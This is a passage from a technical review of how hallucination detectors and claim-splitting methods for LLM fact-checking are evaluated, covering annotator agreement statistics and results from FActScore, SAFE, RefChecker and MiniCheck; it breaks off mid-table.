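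Much of this work follows the method of FActScore (2023). InstructGPT generated atomic facts from biographies, and people revised them, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A separate group of freelancers, who passed a two-hour qualification test, judged the facts against English Wikipedia. Annotating a biography cost about $4, and each contained 26 to 41 facts on average, so one judgment cost 10 to 15 cents, compared with $2.50 for JSFactCheckBench. Part of the saving came from giving each freelancer three biographies of the same person at once.

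### Errors the annotators never see

An annotator who receives a list of claims cannot flag an error that the extractor left out. Suppose an extractor reduces the second sentence of Tarnow's biography to "Tarnow founded the Warnow Herbarium" and "Tarnow directed it until 1979". Neither claim includes the incorrect year, 1958. Careful annotators would all approve both claims, so their agreement would be perfect and the biography would have a factual precision of 100% despite the error.

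In a human evaluation of extractors by Hu and colleagues, Claude 2 had a recall of 94.5%, so annotators never saw roughly one fact in eighteen. If the extractor misses false facts as often as true ones, a checker that catches 80% of the labelled errors catches only about 76% of the errors in the responses. Removing bad triplets has a similar effect, because any errors they contain are removed from the dataset too.

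Letting people revise the claims, as Min and colleagues did, gives them a chance to restore what the extractor left out. Working from the original text also avoids the extractor's omissions, but the 128 faulty summaries that earlier annotators had passed show how much people overlook when they must find errors themselves. A model that suggests errors helps with this, but annotators can then miss errors that neither the model nor the earlier annotators noticed. The kappa of 0.73 that Peisakhovsky and colleagues report measures how consistently two people judged the same suggestions, not how many errors two people would find independently. The researchers acknowledge that some errors probably remain unlabelled.

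### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, P_o, is the share of items that two annotators give the same label. It is high whenever one label dominates. Two people who each flagged a random 5% of claims, without reading them, would agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

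To get P_e, multiply the two annotators' shares for each label and add up the products. Bennett's S makes a simpler assumption, that a guesser picks each of the k available labels equally often:

S = (P_o − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Both coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than the assumed guessing.

Suppose two annotators label 100 claims, each flags five, and they agree on 92. Their labels must then look like this:

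| | B flags | B accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 1 | 4 |
| A accepts | 4 | 91 |

The chance agreement is P_e = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16,

while S = (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84. Many readers would call 0.84 strong agreement and 0.16 close to none, and both describe the same table.

Kappa is a better measure than S for a dataset meant to test error detection. The annotators agree mainly because both accept most claims, and only one claim was flagged by both. A checker that reproduced A's labels exactly would have a precision and a recall of 20% against B's. S is high because it calculates chance agreement as if annotators flagged half of all claims, while these two flagged fewer.

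One set of labels can have lower raw agreement than another but a much higher kappa. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a second annotator relabelled 300 whole answers and agreed on 90.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so neither label can have been far more common than the other.

Akhter and colleagues chose S because their labels were unbalanced, with 58% of claims labelled true, 34% unverified and 8% false. With three labels, an S of 0.81 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 87%. If both annotators used the labels in the dataset's overall proportions, kappa would be about 0.77, so choosing S over kappa makes little difference here. The choice would matter far more if nearly all the claims were labelled true.

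Raw agreement in FActScore was 96% on InstructGPT's biographies, 90% on ChatGPT's and 88% on PerplexityAI's. The same conversion gives kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73, if each annotator used "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant" in the proportions that Min and colleagues report. Kappa drops more steeply than raw agreement because more of PerplexityAI's facts were supported, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

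The basic form of Cohen's kappa requires two annotators who both labelled every item, and it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice when there are more annotators, when some labels are missing, or when some disagreements are worse than others. On SelfCheckGPT's three-step scale, for example, a disagreement between "accurate" and "major inaccurate" should count for more than one between "accurate" and "minor inaccurate". Alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected from randomly reassigning all the labels.

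Average agreement can obscure low agreement on some claims. In *VeriTrail* (2025), where several annotators labeled every claim, alpha dropped to 0.38 for claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure. Some disagreements came from mistakes and others from reasonable differences in how annotators read the claim or the evidence. *VeriTrail* suggests that future datasets also record the distribution of annotators' votes, because a single label doesn't show whether they disagreed.

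Min and colleagues found the same mixture in the disagreements they examined. They attribute about 70% to facts that people could reasonably debate and only 21% to annotation mistakes. One debatable fact was whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, since he had produced a music video but wasn't known as a producer. Another was whether a cricketer made his debut for England in March 2018. Wikipedia confirmed only that England had called him up that month and that he later played.

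Some researchers remove ambiguous cases. Peisakhovsky and colleagues discarded 181 examples in which they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was an error. In one, the summary called an accident "serious", but the source said only that the injured needed hospital treatment. Removing these examples makes the labels more reliable, but the remaining set is easier than the text a checker will be used on.

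### Why agreement on claims and responses is hard to compare

Smaller units usually contain a smaller share of errors, and prevalence alone can move the coefficients in opposite directions. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of false units and wrongly flag 2% of true ones, independently of each other:

| Share of units that are false | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Bennett's S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
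| 50% | 89% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The annotators are equally careful in both rows, but raw agreement and S would make the rarer errors look easier to label, while kappa would make them look harder.

Combining claim labels into response labels also changes the agreement figures. Suppose the two annotators who agreed on 92% of claims label responses of ten claims each, and their labels on different claims are independent. Under the strict rule, they agree on only 58% of responses. S falls from 0.84 to 0.16 and kappa from 0.16 to 0.13, even though the claim labels are unchanged. Some of the remaining agreement is accidental, since the annotators may flag the same response because of different claims.

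Labelling a whole response is also a different task from checking a list of claims. Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Halluscoring 2026* that an answer about Islamic law can be right on its main point and still cite the wrong verse number. An annotator labelling the whole answer has to notice the number, while one checking a list of claims may find it listed separately.

The label on a whole can conflict with the labels on its parts. One rumour in the dataset by Akhter and colleagues said that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France. News reports gave 150 people (144 passengers and six crew), so the claim about the number is false, but the whole rumour is labelled "true" because the rest of it is correct. The strict rule would make it false. Across the dataset, 20% of the whole rumours are false, compared with 8% of their parts.

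*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, reports agreement on several decisions about the same kind of record. Reviewers checked annotations that experts had already made. Kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on its broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type. For the position of the wrong words, character-level F1 was 0.88. This F1 isn't directly comparable with the kappas, because it doesn't correct for chance and the reviewers and experts could also disagree about where an error begins and ends.

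Agreement between a checker and people can also differ for reasons other than claim size. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks clinical summaries against patients' health records. It agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic facts. But the system stored the records as sentences when it checked sentences and as atomic facts when it checked atomic facts, and a given number of sentences held about 2.2 times as much information as the same number of atomic facts. Agreement may have been higher on sentences because the system had more evidence.

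### Agreement per claim, per response and per model

A checker can agree with people about individual claims, about whole responses, or about which models are more accurate. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another.

Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and a checker flags 10 claims, of which 5 are false. The resulting hallucination rate of 10% is correct, but the checker's precision and recall are both 50%. It agrees with the human labels on 90 claims, and since chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44.

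Now let the 100 claims come from 20 responses of five claims each, with one false claim in each of ten responses. Under the strict rule, the result depends on where the five false alarms fall:

- If they fall in the five responses whose errors the checker missed, it flags all ten bad responses and no clean ones. Kappa for responses is 1.
- If they fall in five clean responses, it flags five bad responses and five clean ones. It agrees with people on half of the 20, and kappa is 0.

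The checker has the same claim-level precision and recall in both cases. For a developer who wants to block bad responses, it works very well in one case but no better than chance in the other. An editor looking for claims to correct would find half of the flags wrong in either case.

Hu and colleagues report results at all three levels. With GPT-4 as the checker, 74.8% of the verdicts on triplets matched the human labels, averaged over three kinds of task, and macro-F1 was 59.8. With Claude 2 as the extractor, the correlation between the checker's and humans' shares of unsupported triplets in each response was 0.84 for questions answered from memory, 0.53 for answers based on retrieved passages and 0.61 for answers based on a supplied document. The checker's ranking of seven models by average score correlated very strongly with the human ranking.

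Averaging explains much of the improvement in the rankings, because false alarms and missed errors partly cancel out over hundreds of responses. A constant bias also doesn't affect correlation. A checker that overstated every response's hallucination rate by ten points would still correlate perfectly with the human scores.

A ranking can nevertheless go wrong when a checker treats the models differently. These are the factual precision scores that Min and colleagues obtained from people and from two checkers that read retrieved Wikipedia passages:

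| Scored by | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| A small LLaMA model | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |

The LLaMA checker scored PerplexityAI within 0.1 points of the human score, but it overestimated the score of ChatGPT's biographies so much that it ranked ChatGPT first. The ChatGPT checker overestimated all three models but ranked them in the correct order. Three models have only six possible orders, so a correct ranking is weak evidence by itself.

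### SAFE against human annotators

SAFE, the web-search checker, is known for the claim that it outperforms human annotators. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE and compared its verdicts with existing human labels on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore data. The two agreed on 72% of the facts, which is an S of 0.58 with three labels.

Wei and colleagues then took 100 of the disagreements and decided the correct labels themselves, with full access to the internet. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the human annotators in 19, and found both wrong in the other five. SAFE cost about $0.19 per response, compared with $4 for the human labels.

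The comparison shows that an inexpensive checker can correct many labels in an existing dataset. It is weaker evidence that SAFE judges better than people do, because the annotators had to judge each fact against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web and the researchers also used the web to settle disputes. Annotators who followed the instructions were therefore marked wrong when a true fact was missing from Wikipedia.

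The annotators' agreement with one another also suggests that the Wikipedia rule caused many of their apparent mistakes. Even if SAFE and the annotators were right every time they agreed, the annotators would have been right on only about 77% of all facts. Two people with that accuracy and independent mistakes would agree on at most 65% of facts, but these annotators agreed on 88% to 96%. They must have shared many of their apparent mistakes, as one would expect if the rule caused them. The annotators are often called "crowd workers", which understates their preparation, since they were freelancers who had passed a qualification test.

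Wei and colleagues examined only the cases where SAFE and the annotators disagreed, so they missed any errors that both made. They were also judging their own system.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) introduces another checker, BAFE, and reports that it agrees with human annotations more often than SAFE does. In one example, SAFE ran five searches, got repetitive and misleading snippets, and accepted a claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE ran one search, processed the top five results and judged the claim correctly. BAFE's developers ran the comparison and chose the example, so they too had an interest in the result. Still, the comparison shows that SAFE's success against the FActScore labels did not make its verdicts a reliable substitute for human ones.

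## Experiments that check the same text at different claim sizes

A direct way to study the effect of claim size is to split the same responses into units of different sizes, run the same checker on each version and compare the results. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that correct text around an isolated error makes the error harder to detect, so smaller units should help the checker find it. But they should also introduce mistakes, because each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm and the extractor makes its own errors. Which effect is larger depends heavily on the checker.

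### Sentence-trained checkers and whole documents

Researchers often checked summaries with natural language inference (NLI) models, which are trained on pairs of short texts to predict whether the first implies, contradicts or leaves open the second. Early attempts to apply these models to a whole document and a whole summary performed poorly, with one reaching only 52% accuracy. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) attributed the poor results to the size of the input, because the models had been trained mostly on single sentences but were applied to whole documents.

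In an example from Laban and colleagues, a document has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which is unsupported. Given both texts in full, an NLI model missed the error, putting the probability that the document implied the summary at 0.91. Laban and colleagues then ran the model on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence, and kept the best score for each summary sentence. The first two summary sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, and the unsupported one scored 0.04.

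The simpler of their two methods averages these scores, which gives 0.67, although in a longer summary the high scores could still outweigh the low one. The other method adds a small trained layer that uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six datasets, 5 points above earlier methods.

Both methods shorten the reference as well as the claim, so the improvement can't be attributed to claim size alone. They may also miss support for a summary sentence that combines facts from two document sentences, because neither document sentence fully supports it on its own.

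### Four sizes in RefChecker

*Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the RefChecker paper, compares checking by whole response, sentence, atomic fact and triplet. Seven models, from GPT-4 down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, each answered 300 questions, a third from memory, a third from retrieved passages and a third from a supplied document. The resulting 2,100 responses were short, with about five triplets each.

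For each size, a checker labelled every unit as supported, unverifiable or contradicted. The strict rule gave the whole response the worst verdict among its units, and macro-F1 over the three verdicts measured how well the response verdicts matched the human labels. Three of the checkers are small classifiers that use the internal activations of Mistral 7B, an open model. RoBERTa-NLI and AlignScore are smaller models built for this kind of comparison.

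| Checker | Response | Sentence | Atomic fact | Triplet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| Mistral, nearest neighbours | 45.4 | 50.8 | 46.3 | 55.3 |
| Mistral, support vector machine | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 59.8 |
| Mistral, neural network | 44.0 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of these six | 47.5 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 57.4 |
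| Claude 2 (preprint only) | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |

On average, checking sentences scored about 6 points higher than checking whole responses. Atomic facts scored nearly 4 points lower than sentences, and triplets scored 10 points higher than whole responses. Hu and colleagues conclude that triplets are the best unit.

The average over the six checkers hides a large difference between them. Checking triplets instead of whole responses improved the five small checkers by 11 points but GPT-4 by only 3. GPT-4's lead over the small checkers' average shrank from 10 points on whole responses to less than 2 on triplets. Weak checkers therefore benefited most from small claims, as one would expect if they struggle with text longer than their training examples. Mistral also accounts for three of the six checkers, so it makes up half of the average.

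Claude 2 did worse on triplets than on whole responses. It was one of seven checkers tested in the preprint by Hu and colleagues, but it is not in the published comparison. It was by far the least accurate of the seven on single triplets and often labeled unverifiable ones as contradicted. The strict rule magnifies such mistakes. Including Claude 2 reduces the average lead of triplets over whole responses from 9.9 points to 7.7, although the text of both the preprint and the published paper gives the lead as 10.

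The ranking may also depend on the strict rule, the only method Hu and colleagues tried here for combining verdicts. Under a more lenient rule, fewer of the false alarms that come with small claims would affect the combined verdict, so the order of the four sizes could change.

### Labels made from triplets

The human labels in this test probably bias the comparison towards triplets. Annotators judged only the triplets that Claude 2 had extracted. Hu and colleagues don't describe any separate labelling of whole responses, so each response's label must come from combining its triplet labels.

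If the extractor leaves out a response's only error, the response is labeled supported, and a checker that reads the full text and catches the error is marked wrong. Claude 2 missed about one fact in eighteen, so if its omissions were independent, roughly a quarter of five-fact responses would be missing at least one fact. Far fewer would be mislabeled, because many missed facts are true and many missed false ones are in responses that contain another error.

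The choice of questions may have added to the bias. Hu and colleagues kept the 100 hardest of 1,000 questions in each of the three settings. They measured difficulty by counting how many whole responses from four models were flagged by a checker built on another model, Falcon 40B. False alarms from this checker also made a question look hard, so the test may contain an unusually large amount of text that whole-response checkers misjudge.

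Neither problem explains the whole pattern. Labels made from triplets give sentence-level checking no obvious advantage, yet it beats whole-response checking by 7 points among the five small checkers. The lead of triplets over sentences, 4 points on average and 2 for GPT-4, is the result most open to doubt. To test whether that lead is real, annotators would have to label the responses directly, without seeing any triplets.

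The labels also leave out errors that triplets cannot express. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the format is too restrictive for complex meanings and handles errors of reasoning badly, because each triplet covers only a small piece of the text. Suppose a response said that Tarnow's herbarium would have closed if the city had not bought it. The triplet (herbarium, closed in, 1979) would present the closure as a fact. Since the researchers removed triplets that misstated the response, a mistake in the original condition would have no label. Whole responses and sentences keep the condition, but their scores in this test don't reflect that advantage.

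### Why atomic facts did worse than sentences

Hu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between claims. In their example, a response gives the wrong year when it states that the English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls originally performed "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983. The sentence yields three triplets but five atomic facts, including that someone originally performed the song and that A Flock of Seagulls originally performed it. If the year had been correct and a checker had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, it would flag the sentence 23% of the time using the atomic facts and 14% using the triplets. Overlapping claims tend to share errors, so the real difference would be smaller.

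Later evidence confirms that atomic facts often overlap. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) rated the claims that several extractors produced from 25 responses. When a Llama model split sentences using FActScore's prompt, almost every sentence had at least one claim that repeated another. The three raters were co-authors, but they didn't know which method had produced which claims, and all three agreed in 93% of cases.

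Overlap is unlikely to be the only cause, because GPT-4 lost 9 points between sentences and atomic facts while the five small checkers lost 2 to 5 on the same text. Hu and colleagues didn't rerun the test without repeated facts, and they measured extraction quality only for triplets. The atomic facts may have been badly written, or GPT-4 may have been too strict with fragments such as "'I Ran (So Far Away)' was originally performed."

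### Newer text, two sizes

The checkers in RefChecker's comparison and the models that wrote the responses all date from 2023 or earlier. If GPT-4 gained less from triplets than the small checkers did because it is more capable in general, a 2026 model would gain even less, but one strong checker is too few to establish a trend.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on single claims and on sentences, using text from newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detectors measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. The paper scores them by area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated claim or sentence as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best detector for each combination of model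 and dataset scored between 0.67 and 0.80 on single claims, while no detector scored above 0.716 on sentences.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so the rarity of errors among small claims cannot explain the gap. However, the labels came from FActScore's automatic grades, which are sometimes wrong. The experiment also scored claims and sentences separately. It is evidence that a single claim is easier to judge than a sentence, but it did not test whether combining the claim verdicts would give a better verdict on the sentence.

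### Agreement with human hallucination rates

Hu and colleagues also compared RefChecker with three complete systems that use other units: SelfCheckGPT (sentences), FActScore and FacTool (both atomic facts). Each system estimated how much of every response was hallucinated, and the researchers correlated the estimates with the share of triplets that people had labelled as unsupported. These are the Pearson correlations:

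| System | From memory | Retrieved passages | Supplied document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| FActScore | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| FacTool | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| RefChecker: GPT-4 extractor, GPT-4 checker | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| RefChecker: GPT-4 extractor, RoBERTa-NLI checker | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| RefChecker: GPT-4 extractor, Mistral-based checker | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
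| RefChecker: fine-tuned Mistral extractor, GPT-4 checker | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The published paper reports that RefChecker beat "the best alternative", FacTool, by 18.2 to 27.2 points (0.18 to 0.27). The preprint reported a lead of 6.8 to 26.1 points, with Claude 2 as the extractor. For supplied documents, however, SelfCheckGPT did better than FacTool, and RefChecker led SelfCheckGPT by 18 points, compared with 27 over FacTool.

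These margins don't measure the effect of claim size, because the systems also differ in many other ways. SelfCheckGPT and FActScore used ChatGPT as the checker, while RefChecker's best version used GPT-4. FActScore also used an older extractor, and SelfCheckGPT consults no reference. FacTool is the closest match to RefChecker, with GPT-4 as both extractor and checker, but its prompts differ and it gives two verdicts instead of three. The human scores used to judge every system were again shares of triplets.

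The table also includes a more controlled comparison, which changes the checker but keeps the extractor and the unit fixed. Replacing GPT-4 with the Mistral-based checker lowered the correlation on retrieved passages from 0.65 to 0.28, below all three rival systems. That drop is larger than any of RefChecker's leads over FacTool. Replacing GPT-4 as the extractor with the small fine-tuned model changed the correlations by about 0.03 in either direction.

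The small extractor did well because its training worked. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on triplets that Mixtral, a larger open model, had extracted from 10,000 responses. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the results:

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Seconds per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 82.2% | 68.2% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 90.5% | 84.8% | 1.7 |
| Mixtral | 86.7% | 80.2% | 5.7 |
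| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 88.6% | 8.7 |

On SelfCheckGPT's own dataset, where people labelled sentences instead of triplets, RefChecker's lead over SelfCheckGPT was much smaller. The best version of RefChecker reached a correlation of 0.81, against 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT, and some versions scored lower than SelfCheckGPT. The dataset consists entirely of biographies written by GPT-3, so the smaller lead may be due to the kind of text as much as to the sentence labels.

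### A ladder of claim sizes

Sentences, atomic facts and triplets differ in form as well as size. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, varied the amount of information while keeping ordinary sentences throughout. They define the atomicity of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim).

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, one with four has 2 and one with sixteen has 4. A higher atomicity therefore means a larger claim, even though "more atomic" usually means smaller.

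To create claims of different sizes, Lu and colleagues started from the human-revised atomic facts in the FActScore data for ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. They merged facts into pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on, up to sixteen facts per claim. A merged claim counts as true only if all its parts are true. For the lowest level, −1, they used a model to break single facts into smaller claims, some of them trivial. For example, "The String is a collection of poetry" became "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry".

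They tested three checkers, giving each one retrieved passages, a few example verdicts, or only the claim. At each atomicity level, they measured the checker's confidence as the absolute difference between the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". With retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident at atomicity 0, an older Llama 7B at 1, and a T5 model fine-tuned for this task at 2. Without passages or examples, Llama 3 8B was most confident at 2. The claim size that produced the highest confidence therefore depended on the evidence as well as the model.

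Lu and colleagues use confidence because it needs no human labels, and they report a correlation of 0.88 between confidence and accuracy across models, sources and sizes. But in their main results, on single facts from PerplexityAI split further with FActScore's prompt, Llama 3 8B was more confident with example verdicts (0.68) than with retrieved passages (0.63), although its accuracy was only 27% with the examples and 56% with the passages. A peak in confidence at one claim size therefore does not establish that a checker is most accurate at that size.

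Accuracy is also hard to compare between claim sizes, because merging facts into larger claims changes the share that are false. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, six combinations of splitting prompt and checker set-up all had an accuracy of exactly 83.5%, probably because the checker rejected every claim and 83.5% of them were false. On PerplexityAI's four-fact claims, five combinations scored 39.2%, which suggests that the checker again rejected everything but only about 39% of the claims were false.

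### Learning when to split

Since the preferred size varied, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to choose it. The extractor and the checker stay fixed. At each step:

1. The network looks at the current list of claims and decides whether to split the next one.
2. If it decides to split, the extractor divides the claim into two parts of roughly equal length.
3. The checker judges the original and the parts. The reward is the average confidence on the parts minus the confidence on the original.
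4. The process continues, taking larger claims first, until the network has decided to leave every remaining claim whole.

The reward needs no labels, but it pays as much for a confident mistake as for a confident correct verdict.

In one example, two sentences describe tennis player Gabriela Sabatini's retirement, her interest in fashion and fragrance design, and her foundation. FActScore's prompt splits them into eight claims. Another prompt splits them into eleven, including one that states only that she established the foundation after she retired. The learned policy, trained for Llama 3 8B without evidence, returns the two sentences nearly unchanged.

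The abstract reports that the policy improved accuracy by 0.12, or 12 points, on average across checkers, datasets and sizes. In the detailed results, this gain applies only to two-fact and four-fact claims from PerplexityAI. On ChatGPT claims of the same sizes, the policy raised confidence above the average of four hand-written splitting prompts in all six comparisons. Accuracy fell in five of the six, and by 11 points on average. The accuracies for four-fact claims show the contrast:

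| Checker set-up | ChatGPT, hand-written prompts | ChatGPT, learned policy | PerplexityAI, hand-written prompts | PerplexityAI, learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved passages | 84.8% | 65.2% | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Example verdicts | 83.5% | 75.0% | 38.9% | 46.4% |
| No context | 82.0% | 50.9% | 38.5% | 42.1% |

Lu and colleagues call the change on ChatGPT's claims a negligible improvement. They think these claims are more complex and too hard for an 8-billion-parameter checker, so its confidence can rise without its accuracy improving.

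Another possible explanation is the share of true claims in each dataset. The learned policy splits less, so under the strict rule the checker has fewer chances to reject a claim. Fewer rejections improve accuracy on PerplexityAI's four-fact claims, most of which are true, and reduce it on ChatGPT's, most of which are false. This would explain the large fall in accuracy on ChatGPT's claims, which a difficult dataset alone would not. If this explanation is right, much of the 12-point gain came from accepting more claims, and the checker may not have become much better at telling true claims from false ones.

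The gain also depended on the extractor. When Lu and colleagues repeated the PerplexityAI test with DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, in place of Llama 3 70B, the average improvement over the same four prompts was about 5 points.

### Training the extractor on the checker's verdicts

Lu's policy determines when to split but does not change the extractor. Magomere and colleagues instead trained the extractor, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate 13,700 examples from a much larger Llama model. In each example, the larger model finds the checkable part of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, notes relations such as cause or time, and then lists the claims.

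The second stage used reinforcement learning on 2,300 two-fact and four-fact claims from Lu's ladder. One part of the reward is for correct formatting. Another comes from a larger Llama model that checks whether each claim is complete, explicit and faithful to the text. The third depends on whether the checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, reaches the right verdict:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the original sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the checker gives to the extracted claims. Suppose a false sentence yields two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then p is 0.3 and the reward is 0.91. If the extractor had left the sentence whole and the checker had given it 0.6, the reward would have been only 0.64. Unlike Lu's reward, this one penalizes confident mistakes.

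Magomere and colleagues report an average macro-F1 of 71.8 for their claim extractor over six test sets, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 for FActScore's. At least some of the figures behind these averages are not macro-F1. On BingChat, a set of 396 long responses from Microsoft Copilot, they list 59.2 for their extractor and 67.6 for Lu's policy. Both numbers match the F1 for supported responses alone, calculated from the recall they report for each class. The actual macro-F1 would be about 56 for their extractor and 41 for Lu's policy, which reverses the ranking. Lu's policy accepted nearly everything and caught only 8% of the unsupported responses.

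Balanced accuracy avoids this problem:

| Extractor | Claims per input | Biographies (four sets) | FELM | BingChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 70.4% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 76.4% | 59.6% | 52.2% |
| New prompt, no training | 7.8 | 74.6% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| New prompt, trained | 8.1 | 79.1% | 56.4% | 55.5% |
| Lu's learned policy | 1.7 | 70.5% | 55.3% | 50.9% |

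FActScore's prompt divided claims built from two annotated facts into about eleven pieces, and its low score fits the idea that claims can be split too finely. Lu's policy, at the other extreme, used a different and probably weaker checker, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of large claims. VeriScore's prompt and the trained extractor produced almost the same number of claims, yet the trained extractor scored nearly 3 points higher on biographies, so claim size can't explain much of that difference.

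Training helped only on biographies, which come from the same two sources as the reinforcement learning data. The trained extractor did no better than the same model with the prompt alone on BingChat or on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to questions about world knowledge. On BingChat, all the methods scored close to the 50% that guessing would give.

Magomere and colleagues also trained the extractor without the imitation stage and without the reward for well-written claims, leaving only the rewards for format and the checker's verdict. It then produced 1.5 claims per input instead of 2.0 on one PerplexityAI set, and 3.4 instead of 5.1 on FELM. Its reported F1 rose by 5 points on the PerplexityAI set, where the text resembled its training data, and fell by nearly 4 on FELM. We can't tell from the counts whether the extractor wrote larger claims or left out facts.

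Finally, they paired the trained extractor with ClearCheck-8B, a checker it had not trained with. Balanced accuracy was 3 to 13 points higher than with an untrained Llama 8B extractor on four of the six sets, and lower on the other two. At least part of what the extractor had learned was therefore useful with a different checker.

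## Experiments that compare checking with and without splitting

Splitting a text into claims takes extra computation and can introduce mistakes, so it is worth doing only if the checker judges the parts more accurately than the original text, or if someone needs to know which part is wrong. Early results on whether splitting improves accuracy were mixed. Kamoi and colleagues, who built WiCE in 2023, reported that splitting helped an NLI model. A year later, *MiniCheck* applied the same splitting prompt to other checkers and found no consistent gain. On the FELM benchmark, checking claim by claim made ChatGPT more accurate and GPT-4 less accurate, according to Hu, Long and Wang.

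### Eight checkers reading a fixed document

*MiniCheck* tested checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a statement, usually a sentence. Each checker evaluated every statement whole, then evaluated its atomic facts against the same document under the strict rule. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Whole statement | Split | Change |
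| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | 72.6% | 72.7% | +0.1 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 72.7% | 73.2% | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |

Splitting required two to four times as many checks. With GPT-4, it raised the cost of checking the 13,000 test items from $107 to $212 and improved the score by 0.3 points.

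The MiniCheck models had little to gain from splitting because they are already trained to check several facts at once. To make the training examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each atomic fact in a claim that support the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document containing all the sentences and further documents with one sentence missing. Removing one sentence changes the correct verdict on the same claim, so a model has to check every fact in the claim to do well.

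Because the document was fixed, the test measured only how splitting affects judgment. A system that must first search for evidence may still need small claims as search queries, as a footnote in *MiniCheck* points out.

### Four datasets and three ways of splitting

Hu, Long and Wang included the search for evidence in their experiments. They used two sets of single statements, WiCE and ClaimDecomp (political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact), and two sets of chatbot responses, FELM and BingChat. GPT-4o-mini split each text using the prompts from WiCE, FActScore and VeriScore. FActScore's prompt is designed to produce the smallest facts, while VeriScore's extracts only verifiable claims.

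Each claim then got its own evidence, three Wikipedia articles for WiCE and ten Google results for the other datasets. The checkers were AlignScore, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini, which they did not run on WiCE. The harmonic mean of the claim scores decided the verdict. In the unsplit condition, the whole text served as both the search query and the claim. These are the balanced accuracies:

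| Dataset | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
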